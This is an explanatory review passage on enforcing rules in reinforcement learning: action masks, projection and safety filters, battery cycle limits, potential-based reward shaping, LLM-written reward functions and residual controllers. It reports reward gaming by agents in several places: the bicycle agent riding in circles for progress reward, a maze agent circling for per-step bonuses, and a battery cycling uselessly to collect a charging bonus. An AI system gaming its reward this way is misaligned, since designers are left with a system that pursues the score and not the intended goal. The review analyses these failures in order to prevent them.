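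Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this decline is exponential under two conditions. The forbidden action must be worse than some permitted action wherever the agent has been, and the network must represent the staircase much as it represents those other places. After T updates, the action's probability on the unvisited staircase is at most

exp(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of all the downward pushes so far. The mask removes those pushes. In the end, though, the unmasked agents largely recovered. The strongest type of network reached an average return of 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it, and in a simpler version of the game the mask brought no gain.

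### What remains when the mask is removed

Because of the same zero, the network is not trained to recognise when an action is forbidden. Huang and Ontañón tested how much this matters in µRTS, a small strategy game in which a worker collects resources and carries them to a base. At each step the agent must select the map square of the unit it will command. Usually only two squares are valid, so a random choice is valid one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map and about one time in 290 on a 24 × 24 map.

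They trained PPO agents with a mask on this choice, then tested the same agents without it. Other agents trained without a mask and lost reward for each invalid action, with four penalties tried between 0 and 1 point. The table gives average returns over four seeds, using the best penalty for each map.

| Map | Mask in place | Mask removed after training | Best penalty, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
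| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

On the larger maps, most of the agents penalised for invalid actions learned to avoid them but collected almost nothing. Agents trained with a mask kept some useful behaviour after it was removed, but on the 16 × 16 map they selected an invalid square about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

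The loss can be far worse. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the true masks in Craftax, the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In a simpler game where the agent has to open doors, masked agents scored close to the maximum of 1 with the masks and between 0.1 and 0.3 without them. The masked networks' representations of situations where an action was valid and where it was invalid had a correlation of about 0.8 or more, so the policy had little basis for telling them apart.

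Their remedy is to keep the mask during training and also train the network to predict which actions are valid. At test time, these predictions replace the true mask. The Craftax agent then scored 43.2, about the same as an agent that never had a mask. This could help with robots, because the exact set of possible actions is available in a simulator but often not on a physical robot.

### Replacement in Rule-Interposing Learning

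An early system for replacing actions is Rule-Interposing Learning, which Gao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding High-Level Knowledge into DQNs to Learn Faster and More Safely*, presented in a two-page paper. A longer account appears in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each rule pairs a condition with a set of acceptable actions. If the condition holds and a DQN agent picks something outside the set, the system rejects the choice with probability

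P = p₀ γᵗ

and executes a random action from the set instead. Here γ is a decay rate, not the discount factor. Safety rules have p₀ = 1 and γ = 1, so they always apply. Acceleration rules start at full strength and fade with γ = 0.8, on the reasoning that the network will eventually know better than the rule.

In Flappy Bird, the rules stop the bird from flying too high or too low while it passes between two pipes. In Breakout, they move the paddle towards the ball, and in Space War they move the player's plane towards the nearest enemy. The longer paper compares the results with those of an ordinary DQN.

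| Game | Training time saved in reaching a given reward | Extra reward after the same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 20% | 8% |
| Space War | 8% | 82% |
| Breakout | 32% | 108% |

The two largest gains in reward came from rules that amount to a complete strategy, while the Flappy Bird rules cover only a few moments of the game. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds. It is also unclear how long the rules lasted. The text describes them as fading over training, but the printed algorithm counts steps from the start of each game, so a rule would almost disappear about 20 steps into every game.

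The test of catastrophic exploration was a grid with traps. Each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and falling into a trap costs 600 and ends the game. One safety rule forbids stepping into a neighbouring trap. With this rule, the agent never entered a trap, even at the start of training, and it performed much better early on than the ordinary DQN.

The longer paper reports that some rules became "obsolete" because the network had learned them. This is plausible for the acceleration rules, since the agent could compare their advice with its own choices as the rules faded. The trap rule, however, has to stay. The system stores only the actions it executes, so the network never receives an example of falling into a trap and can't learn from experience that traps are bad.

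### Why projection can stall learning

Projection replaces the agent's proposed action a with the closest permitted action â, the one that minimises the squared distance ‖â − a‖². If a battery can accept only 2 megawatts, proposals to charge it at 3, 5 and 9 megawatts all become 2 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

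Suppose a rule limits a battery's charging rate to 2 megawatts, the best rate is 1, and the network proposes 5. The battery charges at 2 megawatts, and would do the same if the proposal were slightly higher or lower, so an accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value. The gradient is therefore zero, training does not lower the proposal, and the battery keeps charging at a rate that is permitted but not best. When an action has several components, the gradient is lost only in the direction at right angles to the limit.

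A common repair is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w ‖a − â‖²

With w = 1, the penalty is 9 points for a proposal of 5 megawatts and 4 points for a proposal of 4. This difference pushes the network's proposals towards 2, and from there the ordinary reward can move them to 1. Because the projection already enforces the rule, a penalty of this kind only has to push proposals towards the permitted actions.

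Designers can treat the projection as part of the environment or build it into the policy network as a final layer and calculate gradients through it. That layer's gradient is zero in exactly the direction where the projection cuts the action back, which limits what the policy can learn from it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the policy, but adding a suitable penalty made this arrangement match or beat the other in a range of tasks. For algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions at random and estimate only the value of each state, the two arrangements produce identical updates.

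A gradient alone does not guarantee a good policy. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared projection with ray masking, which maps a whole range of continuous actions into the permitted set. One version of ray masking always leaves a gradient, yet it produced clearly worse policies than projection in balancing tasks. Projection with an added term that discourages forbidden proposals performed as well as training with no safety device.

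### Comparing the three devices

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues tested blocking, replacing and correcting actions on the same two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone. They trained agents with five versions of common learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while agents without any of them still committed some after training had converged.

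On the drone task, replacing forbidden actions with random permitted ones gave the highest average reward and intervened least often. One likely reason is that random replacements explore the whole permitted range, while projection moves every forbidden action to the edge of that range, so the agent tries the edge far too often and the interior too little. Random replacement would be less attractive in trading, where each change of position costs money.

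The comparison may undervalue masking, because the version for continuous actions shrinks the agent's whole range of actions into a box around a fixed centre, which can leave out many permitted actions. A mask over three battery actions doesn't leave out any permitted ones.

Learning also depends on how the agent records an intervention. If it stores its own proposal with the reward for the substitute, it learns to value a forbidden action as highly as the permitted action that replaced it. Storing the executed action avoids this error, but it made replacement perform worse in the drone test. Storing the proposal and subtracting a penalty from the reward worked best for both replacement and projection, and agents protected this way earned more on average than unprotected ones.

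### Training with a filter and losing it

Researchers often use the term "safety filter" for a device that checks an action after the agent chooses it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained without any knowledge of its filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof requires the same filter in training and in use. It covers only the eventual result of training, so aliasing could still slow or stall learning.

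Two recent robotics papers support the requirement to keep the same filter during and after training. In *FAITH* (2026), task return fell when PPO had not trained through the filter, because the policy had not adapted to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each policy permanently with the filter from its training. The policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, and these tactics depend on how that filter behaves.

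Removing the filter altogether can lead to frequent collisions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) simulated three agents moving among four obstacles. Without the filter, a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions, collided in 98.3% of episodes. The paper attributes this to aliasing. A policy trained with a second algorithm, which stays close to the actions in its training data, collided in only 8.0%, so how much a policy depends on the filter varies with the learning method.

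The paper's solution is distillation, training the policy to reproduce the filter's corrected actions. A learned copy of a filter is reliable only in situations similar to those it learned from. No distilled policy collided in the training setting, but with 16 agents, a much more crowded situation than any in the data, between 2% and 13% of episodes ended in a collision.

Dependence on a device that blocks or corrects actions is harmless when the device can never be removed. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) studies a market with 48 batteries and a total capacity of 2.4 gigawatts. Each battery's policy has a learned layer that outputs any number and a fixed "actuator layer" that converts it into something the battery can physically do. A real battery cannot discharge when it is empty, so its policy loses little by not knowing this. The same reasoning applies to the battery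 policies of Chen and colleagues, which had not learned the limits that their mask enforced.

### A daily limit on battery cycles

A limit on wear is different because the battery can break it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (Karimi Madahi, Claessens and Develder, 2024) studies such a limit using Belgian electricity prices from 2022. Belgium's grid operator charges or pays companies for deviating from their planned supply and demand, at a price it sets only at the end of each quarter-hour. A company with a battery can use these prices for arbitrage.

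The simulated battery holds 2 megawatt-hours and can charge or discharge at 1 megawatt. Every minute, the agent chooses to charge, hold or discharge. One cycle is a total discharge of 2 megawatt-hours, and the daily limit is 1.1 cycles, based on an allowance of 400 a year. Once the battery has passed the limit, a backup controller replaces any attempt to discharge with holding. The limit is not part of the reward, but the agent can observe how many cycles it has used that day.

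These test results are for the agent that performed best without the limit, a version of SAC that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average.

| Agent | Profit per day | Cycles per day | Profit per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | €1,148.5 | 3.6 | €314.1 |
| Limit of 1.1 cycles | €486.4 | 0.9 | €541.7 |
| No limit, strongly risk-averse | €518.9 | 1.0 | €518.9 |

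The limit also changed actions that it did not block. On a chart of the policy by price and battery level, the region where the agent stays idle widened. The agent also waited for lower prices before charging, although the controller never blocks charging. With few cycles available, a cycle used on a small price difference is no longer available for a larger one, and the agent learned to save them. On 31 March 2022, the unrestricted agent traded on almost every fluctuation, while the restricted agent concentrated on the larger swings. The hedged share-trading agent in the Delft experiment never learned to wait in this way. The battery agent had a separate action for holding and could observe how much of its allowance remained.

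The unrestricted agent earned about €660 a day more by using about 2.7 additional cycles, or roughly €240 per additional cycle. The limit therefore improved decisions only if the wear from a cycle costs more than that. Chen and colleagues charge $10 for each megawatt-hour moved, which would come to about $40 for a full cycle of this battery. At that price, the limit forbids a lot of profitable trading, though an owner might still accept it to keep the manufacturer's guarantee.

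The risk-averse agent in the last row had no cycle limit, but its training also gave weight to bad outcomes, measured by the return that the agent should exceed nine times out of ten. It ended up with a similar number of cycles and slightly more profit. A rule about wear and a preference about risk can therefore make an agent about equally cautious, and a reader can't tell from low activity alone which of them caused it.

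### Correcting a policy after training

Training a new agent each time a company changes its rules is expensive. In *Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies* (2024), Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues instead trained a battery agent for profit and corrected its policy afterwards. The agent, a DQN that estimates the range of possible returns, traded at Belgian prices from 2023. It acted sensibly at ordinary prices but strangely at rare ones. At 10:00 in November, for example, it would sometimes stay idle or charge when electricity cost more than €1,000 per megawatt-hour. Such prices occurred only 0.04% of the time, so the agent had hardly any experience of them.

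The correction uses three rules:

- Charge whenever the price is at or below −€500.
- Discharge whenever it is at or above €1,500.
- Act consistently. If the agent charges at one price, it must also charge at any lower price, other things being equal, and the same holds for a lower battery level.

A smaller student network learns to imitate the trained agent, called the teacher. The student's last layer adjusts its output to satisfy the rules by solving a convex optimisation problem, which software can do reliably. This layer is slow, so training also pushes the student's unadjusted output towards the adjusted one. Once the two are close enough, the student can run without the layer.

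The student needed 600 passes through its training data, whereas the teacher had trained for 50,000 simulated days. Training the teacher with the slow layer included might have been impractical. Profit rose by 3.2% on the test days.

| Method | Profit per day for each megawatt-hour of capacity |
|---|---|
| Fixed price thresholds | €341.1 |
| Ordinary DQN | €413.1 |
| DQN that estimates the range of returns | €450.9 |
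| The same DQN after correction | €465.2 |

The consistency rule probably accounts for most of the gain, since the other two apply only at extreme prices. On 29 September 2023, the teacher charged at about €130, then stayed idle when the price fell to about €70. The student kept charging and had more energy to sell when prices rose. However, the comparison doesn't include a student that imitated the teacher without any rules. A smaller network may smooth out odd decisions even without them, so the rules may not account for all of the gain.

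Dropping the layer also means that the rules are learned rather than enforced. Charts of the corrected policy show no remaining oddities, but nothing guarantees that it follows the rules in situations the charts do not cover. The researchers ran the student on a real home battery for a week in January 2024. It earned €5.6 a day, 6.7% less than in a simulation with the same prices. They attribute the difference to delays of about ten seconds per decision, a night of missing price data and lower efficiency when the battery warmed up.

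Logic-Q, a framework for automated trading, also adjusts a policy after training. People write a program sketch, an outline of a program with some details left open. The completed program identifies the market's trend and changes the trained policy's decisions to suit it. A trader can add a view about rising and falling markets without retraining the agent, but the result depends on whether the program identifies the trend correctly.

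## Rules turned into rewards, and when they leave the best policy unchanged

Unlike a mask or a filter, a reward leaves every action available and changes only how much reward each one earns. Sometimes the rule is part of the goal. For example, a trading agent that loses reward for breaking market neutrality is supposed to give up some profit to stay neutral. Other rules are only advice. "Charge when electricity is cheap" is meant to make money, so the designer would want the agent to ignore it wherever it loses money. Reward shaping means adding reward to give this kind of advice.

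Training maximises total reward, so it does not distinguish rewards meant as advice from rewards for achieving the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known failure from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

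### A battery that collects bonuses and loses money

Suppose electricity always costs $20 per megawatt-hour and a battery loses 10% of the energy it stores. The operator buys one megawatt-hour for $20, gets 0.9 back and sells it for $18. Every cycle loses $2, so the best policy is to do nothing.

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 5 for charging at a price below $40, as in the earlier battery example. Each cycle of charging and discharging now earns 3, so the best policy under the new reward is to repeat the cycle all day.

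Another designer scores the battery's state instead of its action. A full battery scores 5, an empty one scores 0, and the agent receives the change in score at each step as a reward. Charging therefore adds 5 to the agent's total reward, and discharging subtracts 5.

| Step | Money only | With the charging bonus | With the state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −20 | −15 | −15 |
| Discharge | +18 | +18 | +13 |
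| Whole cycle | −2 | +3 | −2 |

Both designs make charging look equally attractive at the moment of choice. Only the bonus makes the useless cycle profitable.

### The invariance theorem

The state score is a potential function, Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every step from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path the agent might take. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

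[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. After T steps the sum is

γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero. The shaped return is then the ordinary return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. By the same argument, the value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action is unchanged.

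The factor γ in the formula makes the cancellation exact. With γ = 0.99, charging the battery adds 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Discharging it one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.95. An agent can't keep the gain by holding on to a full battery, because each step of waiting subtracts 0.05, and over an endless wait these discounted deductions also add up to 4.95.

The moving-average reward that Wang and Zhang gave their battery agent roughly fits this form. It amounts to the money spent plus a credit for stored energy at the average price, so the potential is the value of the battery's contents at that price.

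*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a given environment. A charging bonus of 1 would be safe for the battery above, since the cycle would still lose 1. But if a better battery lost only 4% of its energy, the cycle would lose $0.80 without the bonus, and the same bonus would make it profitable. The potential is safe for both batteries, and the designer doesn't need to know how much energy they lose.

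### What the theorem requires

In a task that ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Suppose the trading day is about to close, leftover energy is worthless, and the designer has given a full battery a potential of 25. Ignoring discounting, an agent that fills the battery in the last hour pays $20 and gains 25 in shaping reward, so it buys worthless energy. If the potential drops to zero at the close, the purchase costs $20 and earns nothing. If the battery was already full, the agent loses 25 in the final step, which cancels the credit it received earlier.

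*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same condition to episodes that a time limit cuts short. The condition is easy to overlook in these episodes because the state at the cut-off may look like any other.

*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on output length for training language models, lists two further conditions. The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains.

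### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, explains how a potential affects an agent that keeps a table of action values. It compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives the shaping reward in addition to the task's reward and starts with zeros in its table. The second receives only the task's reward, but its starting value for every action in state s is Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their tables.

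The update rule shows why. The shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Now write Q⁺ for Q + Φ, the other agent's table. The expression becomes

r + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a)

which is the ordinary correction for that agent. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), the same amount for every action in a state, so the highest-valued action is the same in both. Agents that usually take this action and sometimes explore at random therefore behave identically. For the battery, the designer could drop the shaping reward and start the table with a value of 5 for every action when the battery is full. The advice is a first guess that experience gradually overwrites.

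The equivalence between a shaping reward and a starting guess may not hold for a deep network. All states share the same weights, so training in one state can erase the starting guess for another before the agent has used it. A shaping reward, by contrast, repeats the advice at every step. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for equivalence as unrealistically strict even without shared weights, because the agent with the shaping reward and the agent with the starting guess must see the same sequence of samples.

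Something similar happens in PPO, which learns from the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. Once the critic has fully learned the shaped values, the potential no longer affects PPO's updates. Before that, a shaped critic whose estimates start near zero produces the same advantages as an unshaped critic whose estimates start near Φ, so the advice matters most early in training.

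### Why adding a constant to the potential matters

If a potential works as a first guess, its success also depends on the action values the agent starts with. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with the best possible potential, the true value of each state. Agents whose action values started at 0 or 0.01 learned the task quickly, but those that started at −1 or 1 failed to learn it within 100,000 steps.

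Let Q₀ be the starting value of every action. The first time a Q-learning agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The task's own reward can keep a bonus for a good action from meeting this condition. If every step has a reward of −1 and Q₀ is zero, a bonus smaller than 1 for moving in the right direction leaves the total negative, so the agent lowers its estimate of that action and tries something else.

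Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential in every non-terminal state. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises the reward of each step between such states by b. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task's usual reward per step. With r = −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the potential falls by 20 everywhere except in terminal states. Each ordinary step then gains 1 point, which cancels its cost and leaves only the advice.

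However, the agent now gets about 20 extra points for stepping into any terminal state, even if it isn't the goal. In the grid task with a penalty per step, some agents kept returning to a square where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. Runs either succeeded very quickly or never succeeded in the training time available. When the grid gave a reward only at the goal, the constant was much smaller, and the matching value was the only one tested that led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

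The constant b also mattered for deep networks. Müller and Kudenko trained DQN agents ten times for each setting. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. With speed as the potential, agents reliably solved the task only when b was 0 or 1, and 1 worked best, as the formula predicts. The agent without shaping did not solve it reliably. In cart pole, where the agent earns 1 point per step, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than the unshaped agent. When b was above zero, their performance was close to zero.

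Another weakness of gradual potentials is that the discount factor can make the reward for a small improvement negative. If a battery's potential rises from 4.90 to 4.94 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 4.94 − 4.90, or about −0.01. The total over a whole path is still correct, but the immediate reward penalizes the improvement. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each improvement raises it by more.

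### Bonuses that depend on the action

A potential adds the same amount to every policy's return. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this requirement is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can favour some actions over others as long as the best ones still rank highest. Their method, ADOPS, accepts any bonus F and corrects it when it would reverse the agent's ranking of actions.

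The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task's reward (marked E) and for the bonus (marked I). For each step, the method computes

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γ V_I(s′) − F

If the action is worse than the policy's average on the task alone, the method adds Ω − ε to the bonus whenever Ω − ε is negative, where ε is tiny. This lowers the bonus until the action is also slightly worse than average in total. If the action is at least as good as average on the task alone, the method adds Ω to the bonus whenever Ω is positive, so that the action doesn't look worse than it is.

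Suppose a battery policy leaves an empty battery idle and sells the charge in a full one. Ignoring discounting, charging at a constant price of $20 has a task value of −2, compared with 0 for staying idle. With a charging bonus of 5, Ω is 0 + 2 + 0 − 0 − 5 = −3, so the bonus falls to just under 2 and the useless cycle again loses a small amount.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. Three earlier methods for keeping such a reward from changing the best policy did no better than the plain exploration bonus. One subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the game, scaled up to undo the discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a game of 1,000 steps, the scaling factor is about 23,000, and agents trained this way never scored. Another method fades the bonus to zero halfway through training.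 Agents' scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus, but the difference was statistically significant only for a version that introduced the correction gradually (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The gradual start makes sense because the correction relies on the critic, which is inaccurate early in training. The proof assumes that the values are exact and that the agent does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. The test used a novelty bonus, so it is less clear how much the method would help with a hand-written rule.

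### Replay buffers, learned critics and normalised rewards

Some designers revise the potential during training. A 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko covers this case if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives in the next:

F = γ Φₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Deep learning systems can easily break this pairing. DQN and SAC store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so the stored rewards may come from an outdated potential. Bahrpeyma compares the ways of handling them:

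- Keeping the original rewards preserves an accurate record, but each training batch then mixes several versions of the potential.
- Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward for the moment, but the critic's target moves at every revision.
- Recomputing only the arrival term destroys the cancellation, and the theorem no longer applies.

The last mistake can bring back the useless battery cycle. Suppose the designer raises the potential of a full battery from 5 to 8. The stored charging step now earns 8, while the stored discharging step still loses 5. Shaping therefore adds 3 to the cycle's total reward, raising it from -2 to 1.

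Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data. The review found no controlled study of which of these problems is most harmful. PPO avoids the buffer problem because it doesn't train on a buffer of old data, but the values its critic has to learn still shift when the potential changes. A fixed, hand-written potential avoids both problems.

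Taking the potential from the agent's own critic carries a different risk, because the critic then helps set the rewards it learns from. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025), the potential is the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a number η. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning with a table converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Across 40 Atari games, the best overall η was about 2, which is outside the proven range for any discount factor. Training was faster than without shaping, but the proof doesn't explain why.

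Many training programs also rescale rewards to keep them in a convenient range. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless, but a scale that changes during training can alter the balance between the task's reward and the advice. Two shaping rewards that should cancel may then no longer do so if the program scaled them differently. Bahrpeyma treats this mainly as a tuning problem and suggests monitoring the task's reward and the advice separately.

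### What the guarantee is worth in limited training

The theorem concerns the best policy, but in practice training often stops well short of it. In the Mountain Car experiments, the optimal policy was in principle the same for every choice of constant, yet some agents solved the task reliably and others did not. The guarantee may therefore be of limited use to a designer with a fixed training budget.

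Shaping is usually defended as a way to change what happens during training. Some theory suggests that it can help. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong, which attributes the benefit to a shorter wait between an action and an informative reward. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues proved that certain shaping rewards reduce how much experience one kind of exploring agent needs. Neither result shows that an arbitrary potential will help, and a misleading one can slow learning.

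The guarantee is more useful as protection against bad advice. Further training can in principle correct an agent misled by a bad potential, whereas with the charging bonus it only makes the agent better at running useless cycles. This protection also makes a potential the wrong tool for a rule that the agent should obey even when doing so lowers its task reward. If breaking the rule earns more of the task's own reward, it will still be the better choice after shaping, so the designer needs a real penalty or a hard constraint.

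### Bonuses written by language models

Language models can now write reward code from a description of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small simulated mazes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a function that added rewards to the task's own, and a PPO agent trained with it. The model either had a single attempt or could revise the function up to three times after short trial runs. The table gives average success rates over ten seeds.

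| Task | No added reward | Single attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Search a corridor for a key and use it | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped most where the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. In the lava and four-room tasks, agents did best without any added reward.

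Success on the key-and-door task varied widely between single attempts, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. The choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%, so the seed probably had little effect.

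One failed reward function gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle agent of 1998, and completed the task only about 5% of the time. A reward based on a potential would have prevented this, because it adds up to zero over a closed circle, but the experiment did not require that form. Wang and colleagues note that even a one-time bonus for picking up a key may change which route is best.

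Other functions failed because the model got details of the program wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the instructions described the program completely.

Better instructions may also explain much of the benefit of revision. The revising model had received a list of common mistakes that the single-attempt model had not. When both had the same full instructions, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On the corridor task, revision raised success from 84.2% to 99.9% with Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 52.1% to 46.5% with Haiku 4.5. Across three models and two tasks, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

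Automatic feedback can make a reward worse. The program flagged trial runs in which an agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, has no final goal, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The resulting false alarms led the model to remove useful parts of the reward. Agents trained this way averaged 525 points, while agents trained with the simulator's standard reward averaged 882 over the same number of episodes.

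### Potentials from a vision-language model

A designer can also restrict what the language model produces. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes a function that measures progress on each part of a task, and the training program uses that function as a potential. If the theorem's conditions hold, a mistake in the function can slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

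*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compared this approach with adding a learned reward directly. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, judged which picture in each pair showed a robot arm closer to the goal. A second network learned a score from these judgements. One group of agents received the score as extra reward, and another received it as a potential. Both groups also received the task's own reward, which was zero until the arm succeeded.

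The methods performed about equally well in two of the five main tasks (opening a window and opening a microwave). In the other three (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch), the direct reward interfered with learning. The potential improved on the task's own reward in all five. Each result is an average of only five runs.

The model's judgements were often poor. Its accuracy ranged from 75.3% for the microwave to 47.7% for opening a drawer, where always choosing the same picture would have scored 49.5%. In the four tasks from one of the two simulators, it chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whichever order the pictures were in. For the drawer and a door, where its accuracy was no better than chance, the potential still did slightly better than no shaping, while the direct reward could do worse.

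The invariance theorem may not fully cover this method. The potential changes as the network learns, and the program recomputes old rewards in the replay buffer. Bahrpeyma argues that the published description doesn't show that the 2012 theorem applies to these recomputed rewards.

In a further test with the door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Even when every judgement was wrong, agents learned to open the door. They learned more slowly than unshaped agents at first but eventually overtook them, perhaps because the bad advice still made them explore more. Advice that was right at least 60% of the time made learning more efficient.

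## Blending a hand-written controller with a learned policy

Engineers can often write a controller that does most of a job. A short program can move a robot's gripper to a chosen point or keep a car a steady distance from the one in front, though it may fail when an object is slightly out of place. A designer can run this controller alongside the network and combine their outputs at every step, so that the agent behaves fairly sensibly from the start of training. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give the controller once the agent has learned more.

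### Learning a correction to a fixed controller

In residual learning, the agent executes the sum of the two outputs:

u = u_prior(s) + u_learned(s)

Here u_prior is the fixed controller's action and u_learned is a correction from the network. Two research groups introduced the method at about the same time. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to insert a block between two others without knocking them over. The controller moves the gripper towards the gap, and the network learns to nudge the standing blocks, which is much harder to program.

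When the blocks stood in their expected positions, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials, with or without the network. When the researchers turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 with the network. Training on the real robot took about three hours. Without the controller, the same algorithm learned more slowly, performed worse and moved the arm over a wider area, which could be dangerous.

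For the network, the controller is part of the environment. The network outputs a correction and observes the result, so training needs no gradient through the controller. The controller can therefore be any program, including one made entirely of if-then rules.

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, set the network's last layer to zero at the start, so that the agent initially performs exactly as well as the controller. Because an untrained critic can quickly push the policy away from a good controller, they first trained the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold. Performance still dipped early in training and then recovered, but a stricter threshold made the dip smaller.

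They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with five seeds each. These are the approximate success rates for the five tasks whose controllers were hand-written rules or planning programs.

| Task | Weakness of the controller | Controller alone | With learned correction | Learning without the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans only a few coarse moves | 50% | 100% | 100% |
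| Push a slippery block | Expects five times as much friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up and place a block | Overshoots its targets | 50% | 100% | 100%, with about ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook, using noisy sensors | Relies on exact positions | 15% | 80% | Failed |
| Drag varied objects over a bumpy table | Expects a cube and a flat table | 55% | Almost 80% | Failed |

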